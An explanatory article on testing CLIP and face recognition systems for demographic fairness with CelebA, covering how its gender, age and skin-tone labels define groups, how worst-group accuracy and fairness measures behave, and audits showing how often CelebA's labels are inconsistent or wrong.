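# Measuring demographic fairness in CLIP and face recognition with CelebA's gender, age and skin-tone groups

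## What CelebA, CLIP and face recognition are, and what a fairness gap means

In a demographic fairness test, a researcher runs a computer system on photographs of people from different groups, such as women and men, and compares how often the system is right for each group. Each photograph needs a label for what the system should predict and another for the person's group. CelebA, short for CelebFaces Attributes, is a public collection of celebrity photographs that has both labels. Researchers use it to test CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects pictures with written descriptions, and face recognition systems, which decide whether two pictures show the same person.

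### The dataset

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* to train networks that predict attributes from a face. Most people date the dataset to 2015, when the paper appeared at a conference. They selected images from an older collection, CelebFaces, and had a professional labelling company mark each one for 40 attributes. CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, or about 20 per person, according to the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library. Each attribute is a yes-or-no label, such as "Blond_Hair", "Smiling" or "Eyeglasses", which makes a little over eight million labels in total. Each image also has an identity number, shared by all pictures of the same person.

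Researchers form demographic groups from CelebA's "Male", "Young" and "Pale_Skin" columns. The dataset has no column for race or for age in years. The labels are perceived, meaning that they were assigned by someone looking at the picture rather than by the person in it. Wu, Bezold and colleagues found in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) that label quality varies a good deal from column to column.

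The images come in three fixed parts. Researchers fit a classifier on the training part (162,770 images), choose its settings on the validation part (19,867) and report results on the test part (19,962). No person is meant to appear in more than one part. If the same actress appeared in both the training and test parts, a network could get her hair colour right by recognising her face, and the test would partly measure how well the network remembered people from training.

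### Attribute classification and face recognition

Photographs like these are used for two different tasks. Attribute classification takes a single picture and picks an answer from a fixed list, such as "blond" or "not blond" for the person's hair. Face recognition takes two pictures and judges whether they show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) describe the process in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. A network turns each face into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the system compares the two vectors to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set by the operator, the system declares a match. The developers usually train the network on faces of people other than those in the pictures being compared.

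People confuse face classification with face recognition, and the mistake has shaped public debate. Grother and colleagues point to two well-known studies that found poor accuracy on Black women. The systems in those studies classified people by gender, yet many writers cited the results as evidence against face recognition. A system can be bad at one task and good at the other. When a classifier errs, it mislabels one person, whereas a recognition system either mistakes two people for one or fails to match two pictures of the same person.

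CelebA can serve for both tasks, since the attribute columns supply the answers for classification and the identity numbers supply them for recognition.

### How CLIP classifies a photograph

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and pieces of text into vectors with the same number of entries. It scales every vector to length one, so that only direction matters, and compares a picture with a text by calculating their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Because the vectors have length one, CLIP can calculate it by multiplying their corresponding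 entries and adding up the products.

CLIP was trained in batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each batch has about a billion possible pairings of an image with a text, of which only 32,768 are real. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of all the others. Enough captions mention blond hair that, without being given a definition of it, the encoders learn to map pictures of blond people and sentences about blond hair to vectors that point in similar directions. Those directions can also reflect whatever else tends to accompany the word "blond" in captions.

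CLIP can use this shared space to classify pictures for a task it never trained on, which Radford and colleagues call zero-shot classification. The researcher writes one text prompt for each possible answer, and CLIP picks the prompt whose vector lies closest to the image's vector. Full phrases tend to work better than single words because the training texts were rarely single words. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, putting "A photo of a" before the label raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the label alone.

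Take hair colour, with the prompts "a photo of a person with blond hair" and "a photo of a person with dark hair", and some made-up numbers. The first photograph shows a blond woman. Its similarity is 0.26 to the blond prompt and 0.23 to the dark one, so CLIP's answer is "blond". To turn the similarities into probabilities, CLIP multiplies them by a factor that it learned in training, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and applies the softmax function, which makes the results positive and makes them add up to one. With a factor of 100:

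P(blond) = e^26 / (e^26 + e^23) = 1 / (1 + e^−3) ≈ 0.95

The second photograph shows a blond man. Suppose that most captions about blond hair came with pictures of women, and that his picture is therefore a little less similar to the blond prompt, scoring 0.22 against 0.235 for the dark one. Now P(blond) = 1 / (1 + e^1.5) ≈ 0.18, so CLIP predicts "dark". Shifts of a few hundredths, too small to notice in the raw similarities, have flipped the prediction.

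The numbers are invented, but the worry behind them has some basis. When Radford and colleagues ran CLIP on portraits of members of the US Congress, it attached "blond" and "blonde" significantly more often to women than to men. That alone does not prove an error, since more of the women may have been blond. Checking requires each person's true hair colour, the kind of information that CelebA's columns are supposed to supply.

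CLIP can also do something close to face recognition. Radford and colleagues tested it on CelebA photographs with celebrities' names as the possible answers, and their best model chose the right name 59.2% of the time among 100 names and 43.3% among 1,000. CelebA is therefore a slightly odd test for CLIP, which had evidently already learned some of these people's names and faces from internet data.

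### ResNet-50, vision transformers and the linear probe

The backbone is the network that turns an image into a vector. Radford and colleagues trained versions of CLIP with five convolutional backbones, the smallest of which is a ResNet-50, and three vision transformers.

A ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network that slides small filters across an image, most of them covering 3 by 3 positions or a single one. Each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs. The grid of positions shrinks in stages from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7, so that each position sums up a larger part of the picture. The original design then averages over the whole grid to get one vector, while CLIP's version uses a weighted average. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that very deep networks did worse than shallower ones even on their own training images. They added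 shortcuts that carry the input of a block of layers around the block and add it to the output. The block then outputs F(x) + x instead of F(x), so its layers only have to learn a correction, the "residual" that "Res" stands for. Without shortcuts, a 34-layer network did worse on ImageNet than an 18-layer one, but with them it did better, with an error of 25.0% against 27.9%.

A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into square patches and treats them as a language model treats words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds information about its position and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. In every layer, self-attention lets each vector draw on all the others, so a patch of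 hair can interact with a patch of chin from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers to connect distant patches. The final state of the class token represents the image. A ViT has to learn nearly everything about which patches are neighbours, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it needs very large training sets to outperform a ResNet. Model names give the size and patch width, so ViT-B/32 is the "Base" model with 32-pixel patches and ViT-L/14 is the "Large" model with 14-pixel patches.

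A backbone's name describes its structure but not its training. CLIP's ResNet-50 was trained on images with captions, while an ordinary ResNet-50 was usually trained on ImageNet's object categories. Papers on CelebA use both, and results from the two are not interchangeable.

Besides zero-shot prompts, the other common way to get an answer out of a backbone is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the backbone, runs the training images through it, and fits a linear classifier to the resulting vectors and their labels. The classifier multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the sum exceeds a cut-off. Radford and colleagues preferred this to retraining the whole network because retraining can hide what a backbone failed to learn, and a linear probe isn't flexible enough to do that. Zero-shot CLIP is also a linear classifier, but its weights come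 from the text encoder, while the probe's come from labelled examples, in this case CelebA's.

### What a fairness gap is

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 photographs, 900 of young people and 100 of old people. It is right for 846 of the young people (94%) and 54 of the old people (54%), so its overall accuracy is 90%. That figure describes its accuracy on young people fairly well, but on old people the classifier is barely better than a coin toss.

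Something worse happens on the real CelebA. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an ordinary ResNet-50 to tell blond hair from dark. Hair colour was the target attribute, the label to predict, and CelebA's "Male" column was the group attribute, the label that divides people for comparison. Two groups and two hair colours make four cells: blond women, dark-haired women, blond men and dark-haired men. The network was right for 94.8% of test images overall and for 41.1% in the worst cell. (Many papers call a cell a "group" too, so "worst-group accuracy" usually means the lowest accuracy over the cells.)

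Overall accuracy could hide this because blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.9%. If the test images had the same mix, a classifier could get every blond man wrong and lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy. In training, the network reached 99.9% accuracy even on its worst group, but what it learned from those images did not carry over to new people.

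The size of the gap also depends on how one gets a prediction from the backbone. Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, ran the same hair-colour test on CLIP with a ViT-L/14 backbone. Zero-shot prompts gave 87.6% accuracy overall and 72.8% in the worst cell. A linear probe on the same backbone did better overall, at 94.6%, but much worse in the worst cell, at 30.4%. This is probably because the probe, unlike the zero-shot prompts, learned from CelebA's training images, in which nearly everyone with blond hair is a woman.

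Researchers measure such differences in several ways, such as comparing overall accuracy with accuracy in the worst cell, or comparing the share of blond people the classifier finds in each group. In face recognition, they compare how often a system makes each of its two kinds of error at one fixed threshold. All of these measure differences in error rates, which are only part of what people mean by unfairness. Radford and colleagues warn that a company could cite good accuracy on an under-represented group to justify a face-analysis product, then use the product in ways that hurt that group.

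### Why CelebA became the usual test bed

CelebA's first advantage was its size. Liu and colleagues described it as 20 times larger than the largest public dataset of its kind. Wu and colleagues quote an earlier survey in which Thom and Hand credit CelebA and a smaller companion set with being the first large enough to train deep networks on face attributes. The labels also come with the download, so researchers can compare groups without hiring anyone to label 200,000 faces. Its 40 columns give 1,560 ways to pick one as the target and another as the group attribute, although most of them make little sense as fairness tests.

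Fairness researchers took up CelebA early. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to June 2021 and found CelebA in 16. It ranked seventh, while Adult, a set of US census records, appeared in 118. But only nine datasets appeared in ten or more articles, and CelebA was the only face dataset among them.

Since then, researchers have kept using CelebA largely out of habit. Sagawa and colleagues' hair-colour test became a standard one, Dehdashtian and colleagues ran it five years later, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still reports worst-cell and average accuracy on CelebA. Anyone with a new method can compare its score with years of published results, which is a good reason to reuse the same photographs. But much of what the field knows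 about these gaps therefore comes from pictures of celebrities, many taken by professional photographers, and Radford and colleagues note that lighter skin is over-represented in them.

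## Choosing the attribute to predict and the groups to compare

A fairness test on CelebA requires a target attribute to predict and a group attribute to compare across, and the choice of target alone can change the conclusion. Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, trained linear probes on a CLIP ViT-L/14 backbone for 29 CelebA attributes that are more common in one gender than in the other, giving extra weight to rare combinations of attribute and gender. Five of the probes scored above 95% even on their worst combination, while a few did not exceed 75% on theirs. Conspicuous attributes such as eyeglasses and hats scored near the top, and subtle ones such as straight hair near the bottom. Someone who tested only hats would have concluded that the backbone works about equally well for women and men.

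### Blond hair and its four cells

The standard pairing is blond hair by gender, which Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, carried over from ordinary image classifiers to CLIP. It has these cells:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
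| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Total | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

The counts come from *ExMap* (2024) and add up to the official size of each split. *HSFM* (2026) has the same validation and test counts but only 12,426 non-blond women and 11,841 non-blond men in training, because the researchers dropped non-blond images until each hair colour had 24,267 images. They also ran a variant whose training set had 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men, 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women. Two papers that report results on "CelebA" may therefore have trained on quite different sets of images.

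A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the target attribute. In the test split, 20.2% of the women and 2.3% of the men are blond. A program that labels everyone "not blond" is therefore right for 80% of the women and 98% of the men. This gives a between-group accuracy gap of 18 percentage points in favour of men, even though the program never identifies a blond person of either gender.

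Different base rates also mean that even a perfect classifier fails some fairness tests. It finds every blond person, so its equal opportunity difference (EOD), the gap between groups in the share of blond people found, is zero. But it predicts "blond" for 20.2% of women and 2.3% of men, so its demographic parity violation (DPV), the gap in how often each group gets a positive prediction, is 17.9 points. Bringing the DPV to zero would take deliberate errors. The way with the fewest errors would be to call about 1,380 non-blond men blond, which would lower overall accuracy by 6.9 points. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) conclude in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* that EOD is the more practical measure, because it does not require a classifier to be less accurate. That seems right for hair colour, but it is less convincing when the labels are biased, since EOD is calculated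 as if they were correct.

Blond hair has the advantage of a fairly clear label. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, looked through examples of CelebA's labels and counted blond hair among 14 that seemed consistent and whose standard did not shift with the person's gender. The drawback is that the test split has only 180 blond men. Each one changes worst-cell accuracy by 0.56 points, so chance alone can move that figure by several points. In the training split, women make up 94% of the images labeled blond (22,880 of 24,267). Ramaswamy and colleagues measure skew as the more common gender's share of positive images, and treat anything above 70% as high.

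### High cheekbones, wavy hair and smiling

Dehdashtian and colleagues used high cheekbones as a second target in *FairerCLIP*. CLIP's zero-shot predictions from prompts were no better than guessing, with an accuracy of 50.5% using a ResNet-50 backbone and 48.8% using a ViT-L/14, while linear probes on either backbone reached 84.8%. With the ViT-L/14, the prompts had a much smaller EOD than the probe, 2.8 points against 14.0, but this does not count in their favor because random guessing would give an EOD of zero. In their work on trade-offs, Dehdashtian and colleagues found the same weakness across more than 100 CLIP models and suspect that the attribute rarely comes up in the training data. The label is also poor. Wu and colleagues had two annotators mark faces independently, and they agreed on high cheekbones about as often as chance would predict.

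The accuracy of wavy-hair predictions can differ widely between women and men. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) used wavy hair as its CelebA target and compared these two groups. With ordinary training, accuracy was 86.6% and the gap between the genders was 6.8 points. With zero-shot CLIP, accuracy was 74.1% and the gap was 16.0 points. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues often disagreed with the wavy-hair labels and could not tell positive examples from negative ones. They warn that classifiers trained on such a label may behave erratically. Some of the gap could therefore come from how the annotators labelled the images.

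Of the attributes usually predicted, smiling shows the least gender bias. *CAT* (2022) sorts CelebA's attributes by how much gender bias classifiers show on them, and it places smiling among those with little. Blond hair, wavy hair and high cheekbones are among the attributes on which classifiers stay biased even when the training images are balanced by sex. This makes smiling a useful control. A large gender gap on smiling would suggest that something is badly wrong with a system, but a small gap is only weak evidence about how the system will do on attributes more prone to bias.

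Some researchers pick target attributes because they expect a large gap between groups. In *Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Facial Attribute Classification*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2023) looked for the attributes that correlate most strongly with both gender and age, and chose "Attractive", "Big Nose" and "Bags Under Eyes". This makes sense for testing a debiasing method, which needs a gap to reduce, but it probably overstates how unfair the same classifier would be on a typical attribute.

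### Does "attractive" have a right answer?

CelebA's "Attractive" column records only what some annotators thought, so "accuracy" on it means agreement with those annotators, whereas a prediction about hair colour can be wrong about the hair itself.

Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, studied the "Attractive" label as evidence of the annotators' taste. They grouped attributes that tend to occur together into bundles and assigned each image to the bundle it matched best. Among images assigned to a bundle of makeup, jewellery, smiling and youth, 75% of the women and 28% of the men had the label. Among those assigned to a bundle of facial hair, grey hair, double chins and neckties, 6% of the women and 10% of the men had it, though the 6% is a rough figure because few women fell into that bundle. Women got the label more often overall, but the share who had it fell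 far more for women than for men between the first bundle and the second.

A classifier that reproduced these labels perfectly would have an EOD of zero, but it would also reproduce the double standard. Asking more people does not solve this, because their ratings may be steadier than one annotator's yes or no but are still opinions. In *FairerCLIP*, Dehdashtian and colleagues also used a small set of photographs with numerical attractiveness ratings and counted everyone above the mean as attractive. "Attractive" is useful for studying what models learn from their labels, but it is a bad choice for testing whether a system is right equally often for everyone.

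### Groups from "Male" and "Young"

Researchers group people by "Male" alone, "Young" alone or the two together. Whether two values per column can describe anyone's gender or age is a separate question. The same kind of classifier can have quite different fairness scores depending on the grouping. Chiu and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 to predict "Attractive" and scored it on equalized odds, which combines the group differences in true and false positives and is best at zero. It scored 27.8 by gender and 16.8 by age. The gender figure was also larger for "Big Nose" (17.6 against 14.7) and "Bags Under Eyes" (15.0 against 12.7).

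One possible explanation is that networks learn gender very easily. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested pairs of attributes to see which one a network learned more easily. Networks learned gender more easily than all 19 attributes it was paired with except eyeglasses and hats, but they learned 15 of the 19 attributes paired with "Young" more easily than "Young" itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a finding by Nam and colleagues that a correlated attribute affects a classifier only if it is easier to learn than the target. If so, gender will distort predictions of far more target attributes than age will.

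CelebA's annotators seem to have applied the "Young" label differently to women and men. Ramaswamy and colleagues show men labeled "Young" who look older than women without the label. Comparing young and older people in CelebA therefore means using a different age cutoff for each gender.

Combining the two columns gives four groups: young women, young men, older women and older men. Dehdashtian and colleagues used these four with high cheekbones. The reason to go to the trouble is that a classifier can pass a test on each label alone and still fail where the labels meet. Suppose that one is looking for smiles, that each group has 100 smiling people, and that it finds this many of them:

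| | Women | Men | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Older | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| All ages | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 320 of 400 |

The classifier finds 80% of the smiling faces in each gender and in each age group, so the EOD is zero for both gender and age. But it misses 30% of smiling young men and older women, and only 10% of smiling young women and older men. The gender gap favours women among the young and men among the older, so it cancels out when the ages are pooled. If the classifier found the same share of smiling faces in all four groups, the pooled shares would be equal too.

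When Park and He trained a ResNet-18 on "Attractive", its accuracy was 81.2% for young women and 77.2% for young men, but 80.3% for older women and 92.0% for older men. If a quarter of the men were older, accuracy for all men would be 80.9%, and the overall gap between the genders would nearly disappear. The 92.0% doesn't show that the network classifies older men well, because probably few of them have the label, in which case "no" is nearly always the right answer. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive images above negative ones, was 0.40 for older men and 0.95 for young women, though a low base rate also pulls average precision down.

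Four groups make six pairs, so there are six differences in error rate to summarise. Ramaswamy and colleagues, following an earlier study, averaged them. In the smiling example, the average difference is 13.3 points and the largest is 20, so reporting only the average makes the disparity look smaller.

Each added grouping also leaves fewer images per cell, and the test set has only 180 blond men even before they are divided by age. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept only attributes that between 1% and 99% of each gender have. That rule and a couple of other exclusions left 26 of 39 attributes. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) uses hair colour, usually the attribute to predict, as the group attribute, and keeps only the 23 attributes that occur more than 500 times with each hair colour. Blond hair passes the percentage rule, since about 2% of the men are blond, but requiring at least 500 images per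 test cell would rule out the field's standard test.

### Intrinsic dependence and spurious correlation

Base rates can differ between groups for different reasons. In *FairerCLIP*, Dehdashtian and colleagues call a dependence intrinsic when the target and the group attribute are related in the world. Their example is cheekbones and sex, "since males typically have higher cheekbones than females". They call a correlation spurious when the two are unrelated in the world but occur together in the data, and their example is hair colour and sex. They argue that the distinction matters because earlier debiasing methods for CLIP considered only spurious correlations.

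CelebA does not support the cheekbone example. When Park and He grouped the columns by how strongly they correlate, "High Cheekbones" was in a group with makeup, lipstick and earrings, while "Male" was in a group with beards and neckties. This evidence is indirect because the grouping depends on average correlations over many columns, but it suggests that annotators gave the "High Cheekbones" label more often to women.

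The annotators who labeled "High Cheekbones" may have been judging smiles rather than bones. The label has a correlation of 0.68 with "Smiling", and a smile pushes the cheeks up. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) reports how much a network's predictions vary across pictures of the same person. The inconsistency score was 24.4 for high cheekbones, compared with 7.0 for "Male" and 65.5 for a slightly open mouth. Some of that inconsistency is the network's own error, but it also suggests that the label depends on expression, which changes between photographs of the same person while bone structure does not.

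The correlation between gender and "high cheekbones" in CelebA doesn't show that women have higher cheekbones than men. It depends on who became famous, who smiled, what makeup they wore and what the annotators took "high cheekbones" to mean. Finding out whether the anatomy differs would require measuring the faces of ordinary people.

The hair-colour example is shaky as well. Natural hair colour may have little to do with sex, but people dye their hair. If famous women go blond more often than famous men, the correlation is real and caused by fashion. *CAT* puts blond hair and high cheekbones in the same category, as attributes that are not sex-related but still produce bias. Debiasing results don't clearly separate the two attributes either. Zhang and Ré tested their adapters on benchmarks such as blond hair, but in the *FairerCLIP* experiments the adapters also reduced the EOD for high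 cheekbones. On a ResNet-50, it fell from 19.0 points with an ordinary linear probe to 1.0 with the adapters. The reduction on a ViT-L/14 was smaller, from 14.0 to 6.3.

A tester does not need to make this distinction. Testers can count base rates but mostly have to guess at their causes. They need to decide instead whether it would be acceptable for a perfect classifier to give positive predictions to one group more often than to another. This would clearly be acceptable for hair colour, but many people would say it is not for "attractive".

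### Is Waterbirds a fair substitute?

Fairness research also uses a bird dataset, Waterbirds, to study spurious correlation. It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the background correlates with the type of bird, as gender correlates with hair color in the blond-hair test. Zhang and Ré classify both as "confounder" problems.

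Tan and colleagues object that datasets like this make fairness look easier to achieve than it is. They tuned about a dozen debiasing and general training methods on seven datasets, and on Waterbirds many of them improved accuracy and fairness together. One method, DFR, retrains only the last layer of a network and gives the rare cells more weight. On Waterbirds it raised accuracy from 85.6% to 89.8% and cut the accuracy gap from 2.9 points to 1.5. For wavy hair in CelebA, accuracy stayed at 86.6% and the gap barely changed, from 6.76 points to 6.74.

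A background is plausibly easier to deal with than a person's gender, because it is a separate part of the picture and can be erased, while gender can't be removed from a photograph without removing the face. When Dai and Joshi erased the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the worst-cell accuracy of an ordinary linear probe on CLIP's ViT rose from 72.3% to 91.1%.

The choice of wavy hair weakens this comparison. If annotators applied that label inconsistently, part of the apparent difficulty of social fairness is just noise. In the *FairerCLIP* experiments, DFR raised worst-cell accuracy for blond hair on a CLIP ResNet-50 from 13.1% to between 80.9% and 89.9%, depending on how it balanced the cells. The backbone and the measure were different, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, blond hair by gender is also a test on demographic groups, and DFR helped there, as it did on Waterbirds.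 How hard a gap is to close seems to depend on the attribute being predicted as well as on whether the groups are made up of people. Tan and colleagues are still right that a good score on birds is no evidence about how a system works for women and men.

### A checklist for choosing a target and groups

- Choose a target that someone could check, such as hair colour. Leave out "Attractive" unless the labels themselves are the subject.
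- Have two people label a sample independently, and drop the target if they can't agree.
- Confirm that the classifier can do the task. It should clearly beat both guessing and always giving the more common answer.
- Count every cell in the training and test splits and publish the counts. Tan and colleagues' overview table appears to swap CelebA's gender split with its wavy-hair split, so don't copy figures from another paper.
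- Set a minimum cell size before looking at any results.
- Write down each group's base rate, and decide whether unequal rates of positive predictions would be acceptable before choosing a fairness measure.
- Compare the groups by gender, by age and by both together where the cells are large enough, and report the largest difference along with any average.
- Add a second target on which you expect little gap, such as smiling.

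## Checking CelebA's labels for errors

A fairness test on CelebA measures how often a classifier agrees with the published labels. If a blond man's photograph is labeled "not blond", a classifier that correctly answers "blond" is marked wrong. When these labeling errors are more common for one group than another, they can make the classifier appear to perform differently across groups when it doesn't, or hide a real difference.

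### Who labelled the photographs?

Liu and colleagues credited CelebA's labels to a "professional labeling company" but, as Wu and colleagues point out, never explained how the company assigned the labels or how accurate they were.

A later paper, *Fairness GAN* (Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018), describes the annotators more fully, as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited from mainland China over three months. It took this description from *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (Böhlen, Chandola and Salunkhe, 2017), which relied on about a dozen emails with Ziwei Liu, the CelebA paper's first author. The description is probably right, but it rests on private messages written two years after the dataset came out. As late as 2026, Park and He noted that the documentation says little about who assigned the labels or how they settled doubtful cases.

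Böhlen and colleagues suspected that haste caused errors, because they calculated that each person had to label about 70 images an hour. Their own figures give a rate of fewer than six. Dividing 202,599 images among 50 people gives about 4,050 each, and three months of eight-hour days is about 720 hours. The rate would reach 70 only if about 12 people had labelled each image.

### How often do two people agree?

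Wu and colleagues began by asking how consistently anyone could apply the 40 labels. They had two annotators independently label the same 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA images, looking at cropped faces. They sorted the attributes into three bands by how often the two annotators agreed:

| Agreement | Attributes, with the number of disagreements per 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | Eyeglasses 3, hat 14, goatee 16, mouth slightly open 17, bald 18, mustache 22, male 23, necktie 27, no beard 34, gray hair 37, necklace 49, earrings 50 |
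| Between 85% and 95% | Double chin 58, blond hair 101, sideburns 105, chubby 110, five o'clock shadow 110, blurry 118, lipstick 133, smiling 141 |
| 85% or less | Bangs 150, bushy eyebrows 158, young 169, receding hairline 178, heavy makeup 181, big lips 206, rosy cheeks 217, black hair 232, pale skin 237, bags under eyes 284, brown hair 284, big nose 286, wavy hair 299, straight hair 369, attractive 377, narrow eyes 394, arched eyebrows 406, oval face 466, pointy nose 490, high cheekbones 512 |

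Of the columns researchers use to form groups, only "Male" is in the top band. Some of the low scores are surprising. The annotators disagreed on black hair for nearly a quarter of the images, although Fabris and colleagues give it as an example of a more objective attribute.

Many of these traits lie on a continuum, so a yes-or-no label needs a cut-off. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, examined the scores that a trained classifier gave CelebA images. Many images scored close to the cut-off for "Young", smiling, wavy hair, high cheekbones and "Attractive", but few did for "Male" and blond hair. Even eyeglasses have borderline cases, as all three disagreements about them were over people who had pushed their glasses up onto their heads.

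The percentages also overstate how reliable the labels are for rare attributes, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Wu's two annotators agreed on blond hair, the field's usual target, for 90% of images. But they disagreed on 101 images in every 1,000, and the published labels mark only about 148 in every 1,000 CelebA images as blond. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, found the published blond labels consistent. Perhaps the original annotators shared a rule for separating blond from light brown that Wu's annotators lacked.

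### How many published labels are wrong?

For the 12 attributes in the top band, Wu and colleagues went on to check CelebA's own labels. They took at least 500 images with each published value, had two people label them, and asked the two to reach a consensus wherever they differed. They then counted how often the published label contradicted the consensus:

| Attribute | Errors among "yes" labels | Errors among "no" labels |
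|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Necktie | 30.0% | 1.0% |
| Gray hair | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Earrings | 17.0% | 8.1% |
| Mustache | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Hat | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |

Most errors are in the "yes" labels, but "No_Beard" and "Mouth_Slightly_Open" go the other way. Since "No_Beard" is a negative, a "no" means that the person has a beard, and 39% of the people whom CelebA's labels give a beard did not have one by the auditors' standard. (In their abstract, Wu and colleagues swap the two figures for the open mouth, so it is safer to quote the ones here.)

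The high error rates for necklaces and goatees partly reflect a difference in labelling rules, not just mistakes. The auditors looked at cropped faces, so if the original annotators saw the full photographs, a correctly labelled necklace below the crop would count as an error. Stubble also makes beards and goatees ambiguous.

The table's main drawback for fairness tests is that it omits "Young", blond hair, smiling, wavy hair, high cheekbones and "Attractive", because none of them reached 95% agreement. It does cover "Male", so the most popular test in the field has an estimated error rate for its group attribute but not for its target.

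Other audits also found many errors, but their figures are hard to compare. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (Lingenfelter and colleagues, 2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. With 40 labels per image, an error rate of 1% per label would produce that if the errors were independent and evenly spread. For *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022) checked 100 random images on a handful of attributes, such as eyeglasses, smiling and beards. They found 15 images with an error and extrapolated to about 30,000 in the whole dataset. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%.

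Thyagarajan and colleagues also used a classifier to find suspicious labels, as Speth and Hand had done in *Automated Label Noise Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition*. Of the 100 most suspicious images, 67 had an error. This is an efficient way to find labels to fix but a bad way to estimate how many are wrong, because it selects images where the classifier disagrees with the label and misses errors that the classifier also makes.

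CelebA's identity numbers contain errors too. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) reports that Jennifer Lopez shares an identity with Jennifer Driver. Some people in CelebA and an older face dataset also appear under several spellings of their name, almost always a non-Western one. If a face recognition system correctly matched two pictures of such a person labeled with different spellings, the test would count a false match. Varkarakis and Corcoran produced a version with cleaned identities, which has 197,477 images of 9,996 people, but Wu and colleagues checked 100 of those people and found a few remaining errors.

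### Do labels agree across pictures of the same person?

Labels for smiling, glasses and hair color can correctly differ between photographs of the same person. Labels for nose shape should stay the same, as should "Male" in nearly every case. "Young" is in between, because CelebA can include pictures from different points in a person's career.

In *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, Liu and Guo measured how much the labels vary within each person's pictures in the test split. Half of their score is the average percentage of a person's pictures that have that person's less common label. If someone has 20 pictures and is labeled as smiling in 15, that percentage is 25%.

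This number includes both real change and labelling errors. To help separate them, Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of images that are copies of the same photograph, differing only in things like brightness or editing. The face is the same in both copies, so conflicting labels must come from the annotators. Their inconsistency score divides the number of conflicts by the number expected from random labels with the same overall frequency. For blond hair, there were 112 conflicts, and random labels would give about 1,351, so the score is 0.083.

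| Label | Less common label within a person | Copies with conflicting labels | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open | 27.8% | 3.5% | 0.070 |
| Smiling | 26.4% | 3.9% | 0.077 |
| High cheekbones | 23.2% | 6.8% | 0.136 |
| Wavy hair | 17.5% | 8.7% | 0.194 |
| Attractive | 15.9% | 9.5% | 0.193 |
| Pointy nose | 14.4% | 17.0% | 0.425 |
| Blond hair | 6.8% | 2.2% | 0.083 |
| Young | 3.4% | 3.7% | 0.097 |
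| Male | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.005 |

The "Smiling" label often differs between pictures of the same person but rarely between copies of the same picture, so most of its variation is real. The variation in "Pointy Nose" is mostly noise, because labels conflict 17% of the time between copies of a single picture and, given the average in the table, should conflict 14% to 26% of the time between different pictures of one person. Much of the variation in "Young" also looks like noise rather than ageing.

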